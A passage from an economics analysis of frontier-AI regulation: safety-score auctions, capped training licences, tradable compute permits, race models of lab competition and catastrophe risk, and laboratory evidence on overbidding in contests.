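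Without the premium, firms would do as little as they could. If reaching the minimum score cost $500 million, every firm for which approval was worth more than that would spend exactly $500 million. The premium makes it worth spending more. Let p be the cost of reaching the minimum, v the value that a firm puts on the premium, and f(z) the density of rivals that value it at z. In equilibrium the firm spends:

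b = p + ∫₀ᵛ z·f(z) dz

Firms that value the premium more spend more, so a firm that raises its spending slightly overtakes the rivals whose valuations are just above its own. For a firm that values the premium at z, the extra chance of winning is worth z·f(z). Spending must rise with valuation at this rate, or some firms would gain by spending more or less. The integral adds up these increases from zero to v.

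Suppose that firms value the premium at amounts spread evenly between zero and $2 billion. A firm that values it at v billion dollars then spends v²/4 billion dollars more than the minimum. At a value of $1 billion, the extra is $250 million and total spending is $750 million. At $2 billion, the extra is $1 billion and the total is $1.5 billion. On average, firms spend an extra $333 million each, half of what they can expect to gain from the premium.

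In simulations with 100,000 trials, a firm that spent up to 50 per cent more or less than the formula's amount did worse than one that followed the formula. Compared with a bare minimum standard, the auction raised spending on compliance by up to 20 per cent and the share of firms taking part by up to 15 per cent. Participation barely changed when the standard was very cheap to meet, because nearly all firms took part under either system, or when it was very expensive, because hardly any did.

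These gains are less impressive than they sound, because the 20 per cent measures money spent and the simulations assume that spending more always produces a safer model. To support this assumption, Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers to recognise gender and raised the share of training pictures from a minority racial group from 5 to 50 per cent. A measure of the gap in error rates between groups fell from 22.55 to 9.38. More balanced data, which costs more to collect, made the classifiers fairer, but the experiment gives little evidence on whether spending more can stop a frontier model from helping someone build a weapon.

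The comparison also gives firms in the auction a premium that firms under the minimum standard don't get. A subsidy for every approved model would raise participation as well, without a contest, though it wouldn't encourage firms to exceed the minimum. The percentages are also rough, because the simulation formulas treat every firm whose total possible reward exceeds the cost of the standard as a competitor, although some of these firms would lose money by taking part.

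### From a premium to three licences

Under a capped system, the regulator would license only the three applicants with the highest scores, rather than every model above the minimum. Firms would compete for licenses worth $10 billion each, a larger prize than a tax credit. If the score reflected spending exactly, Hillman and Samet's reasoning implies that the firms would together spend the full $30 billion on average. If luck also affected the score, total spending would probably be closer to the raffle's $23.5 billion.

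But under a cap, much of this safety work would go unused, because the losers may not train a frontier model at all. In Bornstein's auction, a firm that misses the premium still releases its model, so its users benefit from what it spent on safety. A government that wants firms to compete on safety can keep more of the safety work in use by offering a premium without limiting the number of licences.

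A training licence is also awarded before the model exists, so the regulator can't test it. The regulator would instead have to score an applicant's earlier models, the security of its data centres and its written safety plans. Earlier models may behave quite differently from a much more powerful successor, and judging plans leaves some room for persuasion, as in a hearing. The Future of Life Institute's safety index, which Bornstein and colleagues give as an example of how to score firms, also leaves some room for persuasion because it averages experts' assessments.

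### How much of the spending would make models safer

Firms will spend on whatever raises the score most cheaply. Bornstein and colleagues assume that the firm and the regulator test the model on the same kind of data, which lets the firm predict its score and also train its model for the test. Keeping the questions secret would make such training harder, but firms would still learn from each round what the regulator tends to ask.

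*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out when a firm can pass a compliance test by mixing models that would each fail. Suppose a regulator requires a system to refuse at least 85 per cent of dangerous requests in biology and 85 per cent in hacking. One model refuses 99 per cent in biology and 81 per cent in hacking, and another refuses 81 per cent in biology and 99 per cent in hacking, so both fail. A firm that sends each request to one of the two at random refuses 90 per cent in both fields and passes, without improving either model.

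It has been proved that a regulator can design licences that keep out every non-compliant firm and attract every compliant one only if any mixture of failing results also counts as a fail and the set of failing results includes its boundary. A single test can meet the mixture condition, but a checklist of several tests usually doesn't. The regulator could fail all such mixtures, but it would then reject some firms that meet the requirements.

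The solution Singh and colleagues propose doesn't require firms to compete with each other. A firm pays an entry fee and receives a licence whose value depends on its test results, for example through the highest price it may charge. The regulator sets the terms so that a firm that knows its model is unsafe can't expect to recover the fee, and so doesn't apply. Singh and colleagues also point out that any test uses a limited sample, so a model can fail on one set of questions and pass on another. In a contest for three licences, luck of this kind could easily decide which firm comes third and gets the last one.

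Duplicated effort would reduce the benefit further. If ten firms each spent $500 million developing the same method of blocking requests about biological weapons, the public would get one method for $5 billion. Some duplication is worth paying for, since ten teams may find different methods and can check one another's results. But firms in a contest have good reason not to share anything until the regulator announces the winners.

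Losers may not publish their work either, especially if they plan to apply again. In the raffle with ten applicants, the three winners account for about $7 billion of the $23.5 billion spent. If half of all spending makes models safer, half only improves scores, and nobody uses the losers' work, the public gets about $3.5 billion of useful safety work, or 15 per cent of the total. If the losers published everything and none of it duplicated other work, the figure would be $11.75 billion. Some of that work would have happened without a contest, so the real gain would be smaller.

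The regulator could require all applicants to publish their safety research after the award. This would probably be worth doing when licences last for many years, but if firms competed for licences every year, they might invest less in research that rivals could copy for the next round.

### Scores that start a race

If a regulator instead scored applicants on capability, so that scarce licences went to the firms that could do most with them, firms would compete by building more powerful models before the award. The cap would therefore speed up the development it was meant to control. Firms would start as soon as they expected such a law, perhaps years before the first licence.

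Giving licences to the first three firms that meet the standard has a similar effect, since firms in effect bid by applying earlier. Suppose being ready one month earlier costs $500 million and the three earliest applicants always win. By the reasoning of the all-pay auction, ten firms would spend $3 billion each on average and bring their applications forward by six months. They would do this partly by hiring more people and partly by cutting whatever takes longest, and safety testing would be an obvious thing to cut.

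Even a safety score can reward haste if the regulator holds the competition repeatedly, as Bornstein and colleagues found in their own scheme. A firm still improving its model's safety when a deadline arrives benefits from submitting the model before that work is finished, because it might win the premium and loses nothing if it doesn't. The effect should be weaker in a contest for licences if a firm can apply only once or must wait several years to reapply.

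### Tradable permits for computing power

A regulator can also limit the computing power used in training instead of the number of firms. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes doing this with permits that developers could trade, modelled on the European Union's carbon market. The regulator would define which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total computing power available for them in each period. Developers would need permits for the computing power they used. Random audits and rising penalties would make compliance cheaper than evasion.

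The permits are risk-weighted. Independent evaluators examine a developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings set a multiplier for the number of permits it needs. Suppose the cap is 4 × 10^26 FLOP and permits cost $7.5 billion per 10^26 FLOP, or $30 billion in total. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would pay $6 billion, while one with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.4 would pay $10.5 billion.

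This rewards safety without a ranking. A developer has a reason to keep improving its safeguards even if four rivals have better ones, because each improvement saves it money. But the cap no longer directly limits computing power. If every developer reduced its multiplier to 0.5, permits for 4 × 10^26 FLOP would cover training runs totalling 8 × 10^26. That is a good outcome if the multipliers measure risk accurately, but a dangerous one if developers have learned to please the evaluators. Reducing a multiplier by 0.1 would save $750 million on a single run here, so developers could spend heavily on persuading evaluators and still come out ahead.

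Christoph acknowledges that computing power is not itself a harm, that developers may split training runs to stay below the threshold, and that monitoring could turn into surveillance of private research. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats training compute only as a first filter because it is an imperfect proxy for risk. The multiplier partly addresses this problem because it depends on an evaluation, but that is also the part firms can most easily influence.

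The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Larsen and colleagues (2026), recommends a much larger system. Governments would cap hardware production rather than training runs, and would auction permits to build robots and AI chips. Owners could trade the permits freely, and the state would pay the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". Larsen and colleagues present the scenario as advice rather than a forecast, and put the chance of governments adopting something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox.

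*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats this plan as a tax on capital combined with a basic income. Companies would pay for permits before they build, so the payment would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax. A small group of owners would still own the robots and chips, but the public would share the income. In the terms used here, the permit price is a transfer, and little of it is wasted.

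*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes a cap of 80 million robots for the United States in 2032 and a price of about $200,000 per robot permit. At that price, the permits would be worth about $16 trillion in total. If the government gave them away instead of selling them, companies would compete for that amount.

### How free permits bring rent-seeking back

Governments often give permits away. *AI Cap-and-Trade*, which Bornstein wrote with Bedi, notes that the carbon markets of the European Union, China, California and South Korea all hand out free allowances. It proposes the same for AI, because companies that had to buy allowances might move abroad. The proposal covers running finished models, not training them, but a government could hand out training permits the same way.

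The simplest method is grandfathering, in which each firm receives permits in proportion to its past use. Suppose a government plans to distribute training permits worth $30 billion according to each firm's share of the computing power used next year. Firms would start training runs this year and next that they had no other reason to carry out. Because permits would be proportional to use, the incentives are the same as in Tullock's raffle. Five equal firms would spend $24 billion on computing power to raise their shares, and each would still receive a fifth of the permits.

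Using a past year as the baseline prevents this, because firms cannot change how much computing power they have already used. They can still lobby over which year to choose. A developer that accounted for 20 per cent of computing power in 2025 and 30 per cent in 2026 would receive permits worth $3 billion more if the later year were chosen. A newcomer that trained nothing in either year would receive no permits and would have to buy them from established rivals.

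*AI Cap-and-Trade* uses benchmarking, in which each firm's allowance is its computing use multiplied by a standard for energy efficiency and by an "assistance factor" that officials can set for each firm. Efficient firms receive more than they need and can sell the rest, which the paper describes as a source of income for small companies. But a firm that uses more computing also receives more allowances, so firms again have an incentive to expand whenever officials update the figures. Officials could set a lower assistance factor for firms that broke the rules or behaved like monopolists. A firm with allowances worth $6 billion would gain $600 million by persuading officials to raise its factor from 1 to 1.1.

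Trading permits doesn't undo this waste. The developers that can make the most of the permits will probably end up buying them, whoever receives them first, but by then firms have already spent money on lobbying and unnecessary training.

Selling permits to companies also does not settle how governments divide an international cap among themselves. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that this will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. Equal limits per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already has. If governments expected limits to be based on existing stocks, each would have the same reason as a private developer to build as much as possible before the agreement took effect.

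## Models of AI competition: what fewer developers would mean for prices and safety

A cap on training licences would make AI more expensive for the people and businesses that buy it. The Cournot model, which gave the value of a licence in the running example, also gives the size of this effect. With k licensees, total output is k/(k + 1) of what it would be if the price equalled cost. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, grows with the square of output:

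Consumer surplus = (k/(k + 1))² · S/2

If the market size S is $160 billion, buyers gain $20 billion (0.125S) with one licensee, $45 billion (0.28S) with three and $55.6 billion (0.35S) with five. They would gain $80 billion with unlimited competition.

A cap that cut the number of developers from five to three would therefore cost buyers $10.6 billion. Of this, $7.8 billion would become extra profit for the licensees. The other $2.8 billion would be lost because some people would go without the service even though they would have paid more than it costs to provide. If the licences were auctioned, most of the $7.8 billion would go to the treasury. If they were awarded through a hearing that anyone could enter, applicants would spend the $7.8 billion competing for them, and society would lose the whole $10.6 billion.

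These figures treat the developers' models as interchangeable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a version of Cournot competition in which products can differ. If the models were half as substitutable as identical products, its equations imply that buyers would gain $75 billion from five developers and $53.3 billion from three. The loss from having fewer developers is twice as large as it is with interchangeable models, because buyers lose variety as well as low prices.

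### Dependence on a few developers

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose licensing partly because only a handful of companies could then build the best models. Apart from the effect on prices, they worry that if thousands of applications run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If most employers screen applicants with the same model, it could reject the same person for every job. The few licensed companies would also have a great deal of influence over AI policy and what chatbots will discuss.

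Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, makes a similar case in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). The commission oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Wheeler's experience, licensing kept rivals out and enriched licence holders, who then used their political power to weaken their licence conditions. Wheeler would instead set standards for everyone who offers AI and create an agency to enforce them.

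The critics also doubt that a regulator could keep unlicensed models out. Narayanan and Kapoor note that training an image classifier of a given quality became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $23 million in seven years. Wheeler compares freely available models to pirate radio stations. This objection partly weakens the one about concentration, because if buyers could easily switch to an unlicensed model, licensees couldn't charge much more than cost, and the cap would harm buyers less.

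Relying on fewer models can concentrate the damage from flaws without raising the average. Suppose each developer's model has a 6 per cent chance of failing badly in a given year and the developers share the market equally. On average, 6 per cent of users suffer a failure each year, whether there are three developers or ten. But with three, each failure hits a third of the market at once, which hospitals or banks may find much harder to cope with than a series of smaller failures. Adding developers helps less if their models share weaknesses. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, note that most leading language systems derive from a small set of foundation models, so they may inherit the same faults. Financial failure can also spread from one firm to others, especially in a more concentrated network, according to *The AI investment race*, a Bank for International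 Settlements working paper on firms that invest too much in order to win a few dominant positions.

Supporters of a cap can reply that frontier AI already has few developers. The Carnegie Endowment counted five to ten in the United States. Choi and colleagues argue that costs are rising so fast that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. A cap might therefore make little difference to buyers at first.

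But the number of developers can also grow. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, which summarises work by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, reported at least 14 companies in the frontier-model market in October 2024 and described fierce competition among them. Even if only a few survived, the threat of new entrants would help hold down their prices in an open market, but not under a cap.

### How rivalry can take resources away from safety

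The case for fewer developers is that rivals may neglect safety to finish first. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin everyone. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

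A much simpler example shows why. Suppose that a firm's chance of finishing first equals its share of all spending on speed, as in Tullock's raffle, and that its chance of a safe result equals the fraction of its resources spent on safety. If each of n equal firms maximises its chance of winning safely, each spends a fraction (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its resources on speed. That is 33 per cent for two firms, 40 per cent for three and 44 per cent for five. When a firm spends more on speed, every unit already spent, including its own, gives a smaller chance of winning. With more rivals, more of that loss falls on them. Most of the reduction in safety comes from the first few rivals, so a cut from five firms to three helps less than a cut from three to one.

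Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm expects to gain from AGI, even after allowing for the risk, only if the number of firms is below a critical level. With more firms than that, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

The critical number also determines whether giving firms more money or computing power helps. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also lower the risk of catastrophe when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability work, but they raise the risk when there are more. A regulator would therefore need to know whether its industry was above or below the critical number before deciding whether to support developers or restrict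 them.

Dziuda suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain. If three firms instead of five shared a fixed pool of support, each would get 33 per cent of it instead of 20. But a contest for licences could use up part of this gain. In the running example, the three winners spend $7 billion competing for their licences, money they can no longer spend on safety. Subsidies for the winners would also make licences more valuable. By Clark and Riis's formula, a subsidy of $2 billion for each of the three licensees would lead ten applicants to spend a total of $4.7 billion more on the contest.

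### How hard labs race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how the number of labs affects their speed. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to put into capability research. In the main version, slower progress lowers the danger because safety researchers have more time to learn before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's future profits. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab is more likely to win the further ahead of its rivals it finishes.

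A lab that takes one more month loses a little because its profits arrive later. This loss is r, the monthly discount rate. It also loses some of its chance of the prize, and with N equal labs that costs it κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In return, the delay lowers the risk of catastrophe. But if each lab accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, slowing down alone removes only 1/N of what would disappear if they all slowed down. A lab therefore accepts the delay only if a month's delay by every lab would reduce the total hazard by at least:

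Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent a month and κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The prize is worth three times what each lab has at stake without it. π is then 0.6 with two labs, 0.5 with three and 0.375 with five. Although π falls as labs join, N − 1 rises faster, so each added lab makes the others less willing to wait.

The table shows Gan's results alongside the consumer surplus from the Cournot example. In the last row, three labs follow a common rule that makes each devote the same share of its computing power to capability research, set at the level that is best for them jointly. The one-lab row follows from the formula, because a lab without rivals has no one to race for the prize and bears all of the hazard it creates.

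| Labs | Consumer surplus ($ billion) | Hazard reduction a lab demands for a month's delay | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 0.25% | 69 | 6% |
| 2 | 35.6 | 5.0% | 28 | 53% |
| 3 | 45.0 | 8.3% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 51.2 | 10.6% | 15 | 81% |
| 5 | 55.6 | 12.5% | 15 | 81% |
| 3, common rule | 45.0 | 0.25% | 69 | 6% |

The chances of catastrophe are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose κ so that three labs would race at exactly that speed. The row for three labs is therefore an assumption, and the other rows show what the model implies if it is right. Gan also tries a starting risk of 25 per cent, which a common rule lowers to about 4 per cent.

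In the model, cutting the number of labs from five to four makes no difference because four labs already race as fast as they can. Cutting it from five to three lowers the chance of catastrophe by about six percentage points. Buyers would lose $10.6 billion, which would be worthwhile if a catastrophe would cost more than about $170 billion. However, other measures reduce the risk much more at lower cost, which weakens the case for a cap. Limiting each of three labs to spending 10 per cent of its computing power on capability research would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 52 per cent, about as much as removing one of the three labs. Among rules that apply to every lab and delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than a year, the best lowers it to 47 per cent. Halving the advantage of a head start lowers it to 49 per cent.

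A government could license any number of labs on condition that they all follow a common rule. Buyers would keep the benefit of more competitors, though they would wait longer for better models. Inspectors would have to check how each lab used its computers, since a lab that secretly broke the rule would gain a lead. Checking three labs is easier than checking ten, which is some argument for a cap. Voluntary restraint works much less well. In Gan's model of three labs, if one slowed to the coordinated pace on its own, the others would cut capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57 per cent.

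The benefit of having fewer labs also depends on how total hazard changes with the number of labs. The table assumes that, at a given speed, the industry's total hazard is the same for any number of labs, so each lab's share shrinks as others join. Gan also considers a version in which every lab adds a fixed amount. The hazard reduction that a lab demands is then 7.5 per cent with two labs, 8.3 per cent with three and 7.5 per cent with five. Each of five labs would therefore race no harder than each of two, but in Gan's calculations the total risk still rises because more labs contribute to it.

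A national cap may not change N by much either, because N includes every lab that could win the prize. If the United States licensed two labs while an equally strong foreign lab carried on, the two licensees would still be in a three-lab race.

### When competition delays a launch or improves safety

In Gan's model, labs race because a small lead is valuable and because they share the losses from a disaster. Choi and colleagues model two firms that can also learn from each other's mistakes. Each firm can launch a product now, or test it first and launch later. Suppose the market is worth $10 billion a period if the products are safe, an unsafe product would bring $50 billion in liability, and each product has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe. A firm that launches now would then lose $2 billion on average in the first period. If testing would reveal any danger, the firms' combined profit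 would be highest if both waited.

Two rival firms may launch early even if doing so loses money at first. Suppose that a firm that launches first would later keep 80 per cent of the market instead of 50, and that there is a 72 per cent chance that both products are safe. The lead is then worth $2.16 billion, which more than covers the loss. Both firms therefore launch early, so neither gets ahead, and both end up worse off than if they had waited. If the first firm would keep only 70 per cent, the lead would be worth $1.44 billion. A firm would then launch early only if it expected its rival to do the same, because the two would then split the initial loss. At 60 per cent, both firms wait.

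Similar technology makes this kind of race more likely. If the two products' risks were unrelated, the chance that both were safe would be 64 per cent instead of 72. A lead of the same size would then be worth $1.92 billion, too little for a firm to launch early on its own.

Similar technology can have the opposite effect when tests are unreliable. Each firm would then like the other to launch first and discover any problem, so both may wait longer than is best for their joint profit. This delay is a loss if the product is probably harmless. But Choi and colleagues find that waiting is usually best when an unsafe product could do great harm to society.

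They compare two rival firms with the same two firms coordinating, rather than more firms with fewer. But their analysis of a single firm shows that a monopolist might not wait long enough. Its timing matches the public interest only if its liability equals the total harm divided by 1 + C, where C is consumer surplus as a multiple of profit. In the Cournot example, a monopolist earns $40 billion and buyers gain $20 billion, so C is 0.5 and the firm would have to pay for two-thirds of any harm. After a $300 billion disaster it would owe $200 billion, which might be more than it owned.

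Rival firms may also restrain each other if they see the risk of disaster as high enough. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. When the risk of disaster is low, both race. When it is high, they do not always both race, and the leader may pause until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what their internal models can do, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts.

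In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) compare two competing firms with a monopolist and show that the competitors always push the technology at least as far as the monopolist would. A firm benefits from carrying on as long as another month raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster in that month, and a rival's progress can make carrying on more attractive. Both firms stop before the technology passes a definite limit if each sees at once when the other stops, but they may never stop if the news takes too long to arrive. However many licences it had issued, a regulator could speed up this news by requiring developers to disclose what their internal models can do.

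Tsoy gives competition a more favourable role, but among companies that use AI models rather than those that develop them. Tsoy considers one provider that sells a language model to several firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. The provider and the agencies can both pay for extra safety training. An agency that does so has fewer accidents, which lowers its costs and lets it take customers from its rivals. Because it ignores its rivals' losses, it invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

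Tsoy's formulas imply that when five agencies offer half-substitutable services, preventing accidents is worth 2.3 times as much to the agency that pays for it as to the industry as a whole. But competition also leaves each agency with less business to protect, so preventing accidents is worth 21 per cent less to each of five agencies than to each of three, and each of the five invests less.

The provider, by contrast, loses nothing directly from accidents and benefits from safety only through the higher fees it can negotiate. If it could charge for half of what its customers gained, it would have only about half the incentive to make the model safer. A cap might strengthen the remaining providers' bargaining position, which in Tsoy's model leads a provider to invest more. But customers with few alternatives would find it harder to leave after an accident. Tsoy's main analysis has a single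 provider and excludes catastrophic risks, so it is of little help in deciding how many frontier developers there should be.

### Which assumptions matter

The models reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about which firms an accident harms. Tsoy's travel agency loses money after its own accidents, so competition rewards it for being careful. In the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a catastrophe ruins every firm, so no firm gains an advantage over its rivals by preventing one. Each assumption can be right for a different kind of danger. Competition may well lead developers to make chatbots with fewer embarrassing mistakes but spend too little on preventing a loss of control over AI.

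Legal liability can bring the second situation closer to the first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds conditions in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. Well-designed private liability makes unsafe deployment more expensive for the firm responsible, and sharing the prize makes being first less attractive.

The value of being first matters about as much. Choi's two firms wait if an early launch would bring only a small lasting advantage. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe with three labs falls from 75 per cent to 12 per cent if speed doesn't affect their chances of winning the prize. A regulator could therefore try to slow the race by reducing the value of a lead, for example by making it easier for customers to switch between models. Gan finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published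 their capability findings at once, because no lab could then get ahead. In practice, publication would be slower and less complete, and it would also help foreign rivals.

The effect of a cap on licences also depends on what happens to an excluded firm's computers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, so the remaining firms get what the others would have used. In Gan's model, each lab has its own computing power, so the industry has less in total when one leaves. While advanced chips are scarce, the fixed pool is probably more realistic, because licensees would buy the chips that unsuccessful applicants no longer needed. Each of three licensees could then train a larger model than any of five could have. Whether that is safer depends on whether they spend the extra computing power on safety, which a cap alone doesn't make them do.

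### A licence as something to lose

High profits can also make a licensee more careful, because it has more to lose. Suppose that a licensee could gain g by taking a shortcut, such as skipping several months of security testing, and that this would give it a probability p of losing a licence worth V. It does better to forgo the shortcut if:

pV > g

If a licence is worth $10 billion and taking a shortcut carries a 10 per cent chance of losing it, the licensee will forgo any shortcut worth less than $1 billion. Economists call the future profit at stake the franchise value, and have tested this argument mostly on banks.

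The scarcity profit that attracts wasteful applicants therefore also discourages licensees from taking safety shortcuts. The Cournot figures imply that a 10 per cent chance of losing the licence would deter shortcuts worth up to $4 billion to a sole licensee, $1 billion to each of three licensees and about $130 million to each of ten. A firm that lost an uncapped licence would lose little or no scarcity profit, though its data centres would still be worth less if it couldn't train frontier models in them.

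An auction takes most of the rent from the winners but still leaves them a reason to avoid shortcuts. A firm that has paid a non-refundable $9 billion for its licence still loses $10 billion in future profit if the regulator withdraws the licence. This holds only if the firm has paid in full with its own money. If it pays in instalments that stop when it loses the licence, it has only $1 billion at stake, and a 10 per cent chance of losing that deters only shortcuts worth up to $100 million. If it borrowed the $9 billion and has few other assets, its lenders would bear most of the loss, and its shareholders might well think a shortcut worth the risk.

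A more valuable licence also increases the gain from some shortcuts. Skipping a $500 million security programme saves the same amount whatever the licence is worth, so a firm with a more valuable licence is less likely to risk it. But a shortcut that gets a model to market before its rivals may raise profit by a percentage, so the gain grows with the value of the licence. If the shortcut raises profit by 15 per cent, a 10 per cent chance of losing the licence won't deter the firm, whether the licence is worth $1 billion or $40 billion. In Gan's three-lab race, finishing a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by about 2.75 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of losing everything would therefore deter a shortcut that saved three months, but not one that saved five.

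All of this assumes that the regulator would actually withdraw a licence, even if that left only two licensees and cost buyers $9.4 billion. Going from ten licensees to nine would cost them $1.3 billion. Companies and government departments that had built their systems on the offending licensee's models would ask for leniency, and Wheeler's account of how broadcasters gradually weakened the conditions on their licences suggests that the licensee would have plenty of influence too. The other two licensees would have good reason to report a rival's violations, and also to exaggerate them, because each of their own licences would rise in value from $10 billion to $17.8 billion if the rival lost its licence.

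The regulator could reduce the harm by giving the licence to an applicant it had previously turned down, since a cap leaves qualified firms waiting for a place. But a firm that hadn't been allowed to train a frontier model for several years might need a long time to catch up, and buyers would have only two suppliers until it did.

A smaller penalty may therefore deter more, because the regulator would be more willing to use it. If a ten-year licence is worth $10 billion and earns the same amount each year, a one-year suspension costs the holder about $1 billion. A regulator that imposed this suspension in half of all cases would deter shortcuts worth up to $500 million. One that could only revoke licences, and did so in one case out of fifty, would deter shortcuts worth up to $200 million.

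## Laboratory experiments on contests, licence auctions and AI races

Economists have run laboratory contests with the rules of Tullock's raffle since the late 1980s. In a typical experiment, each participant receives money and can spend it on chances at a prize, and a computer draws the winner. In the earliest experiment, which Millner and Pratt published in 1989, pairs of people competed for $8. The formula predicts that each will spend $2. On average they spent significantly more, and the amounts varied widely from person to person.

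Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 contest experiments. In 28 of them, participants spent significantly more than predicted. The median excess was 72 per cent of the predicted amount, and the excess in those 28 studies ranged from 10 to 256 per cent.

Spending 72 per cent above the prediction is enough to wipe out the contestants' combined profit in any contest with three or more players. By Tullock's formula, n players spend the full value of the prize when their spending exceeds the prediction by a fraction 1/(n − 1), which is 100 per cent for two players, 50 per cent for three and 11 per cent for ten. In several studies participants lost money on average, though they could have spent nothing. In the running example, where the three licences are worth $30 billion, the same excess would bring total spending to $27 billion with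 five applicants and $40 billion with ten.

People overspend in some kinds of contest but not in others. Sheremeta notes that theory predicts average effort well in rank-order tournaments, where the best performance wins but luck affects performance. Awarding licences by safety score would resemble such a tournament if the tests were imperfect. If the tests measured spending exactly, it would be closer to an all-pay auction, in which participants do overspend.

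### Why participants overspend

One common explanation for overspending is that people make mistakes. Someone who didn't understand the game at all might bid any amount up to their whole budget, so people with bigger budgets would overspend more. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for a prize of 120 units, where the predicted bid is 22.5. Participants with 60 units to spend bid 29.3 on average, so their groups spent 98 per cent of the prize's value. Those with 40 units bid 21.0, and their groups spent 70 per cent. Both studies that found no significant overspending had also given participants small budgets relative to the prize.

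A bigger budget also makes people richer, which may change how they bid even if they make no mistakes. A later comment on the review, *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2016), reanalysed the same data and found that overspending may rise with the budget and then fall. So the applicants with the most cash wouldn't necessarily overspend the most.

Mistakes in these contests also lose players little money and are hard to notice. If three rivals bid as predicted, a fourth player who bids twice the predicted amount still makes a small profit on average. After each round, that player learns only whether the bid won. Participants bid less with practice, but usually still overspend at the end of the experiment.

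Some people also seem to enjoy winning. After 30 rounds of a contest for 120 units, Sheremeta asked participants to bid for a prize of zero. More than 40 per cent bid something, and those who bid more had also tended to bid more for the real prize. Some may have been confused or thought the experimenter expected a bid. In another experiment that Sheremeta reviews, 67 per cent of participants behaved as if they cared about earning more than their rivals as well as about their own earnings.

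### Whether companies would overspend as much

The enjoyment of winning probably matters less when the prize is worth billions. If contestants value winning itself at w, they bid as though a prize of V were worth V + w. To explain an excess of 72 per cent on an $8 prize, the pleasure of winning would have to be worth $5.76, which is believable. To explain the same excess on a $10 billion licence, it would have to be worth $7.2 billion. The founder of an AI company might care a great deal about being one of three people allowed to build the most powerful systems, but the other shareholders would have less reason to pay for that.

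Groups usually make better decisions too. Pairs of participants who decided together bid 25 per cent less than individuals. People who had earned their money before the contest bid less than those who had received it from the experimenter, and people who disliked risk or losses also bid less. A board that takes advice and has to explain its spending to investors is in some ways more like these cautious bidders. However, its members are mostly spending other people's money, and they get far less practice than a participant who plays 30 rounds in an afternoon, because a firm might apply for a training licence only once in ten years. If the firm lost, it would find it hard to tell whether it had spent too little or should not have applied at all.

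The 72 per cent figure is therefore a poor forecast for AI companies. The direction of the results is more useful, especially for results that agree with theory, such as the finding that people spend more when the prize is larger.

A small group of applicants might also agree to spend less. Sheremeta reports that when two contestants can talk to each other, they usually agree on bids close to zero. In other experiments, people paid a rival to avoid a contest or settled it by tossing a coin, even when the result wasn't binding. Five frontier developers could probably agree more easily than 24 could. Such an agreement would save money, but competition law might forbid it, and the regulator would learn less about the applicants.

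### More rivals, several prizes and free entry

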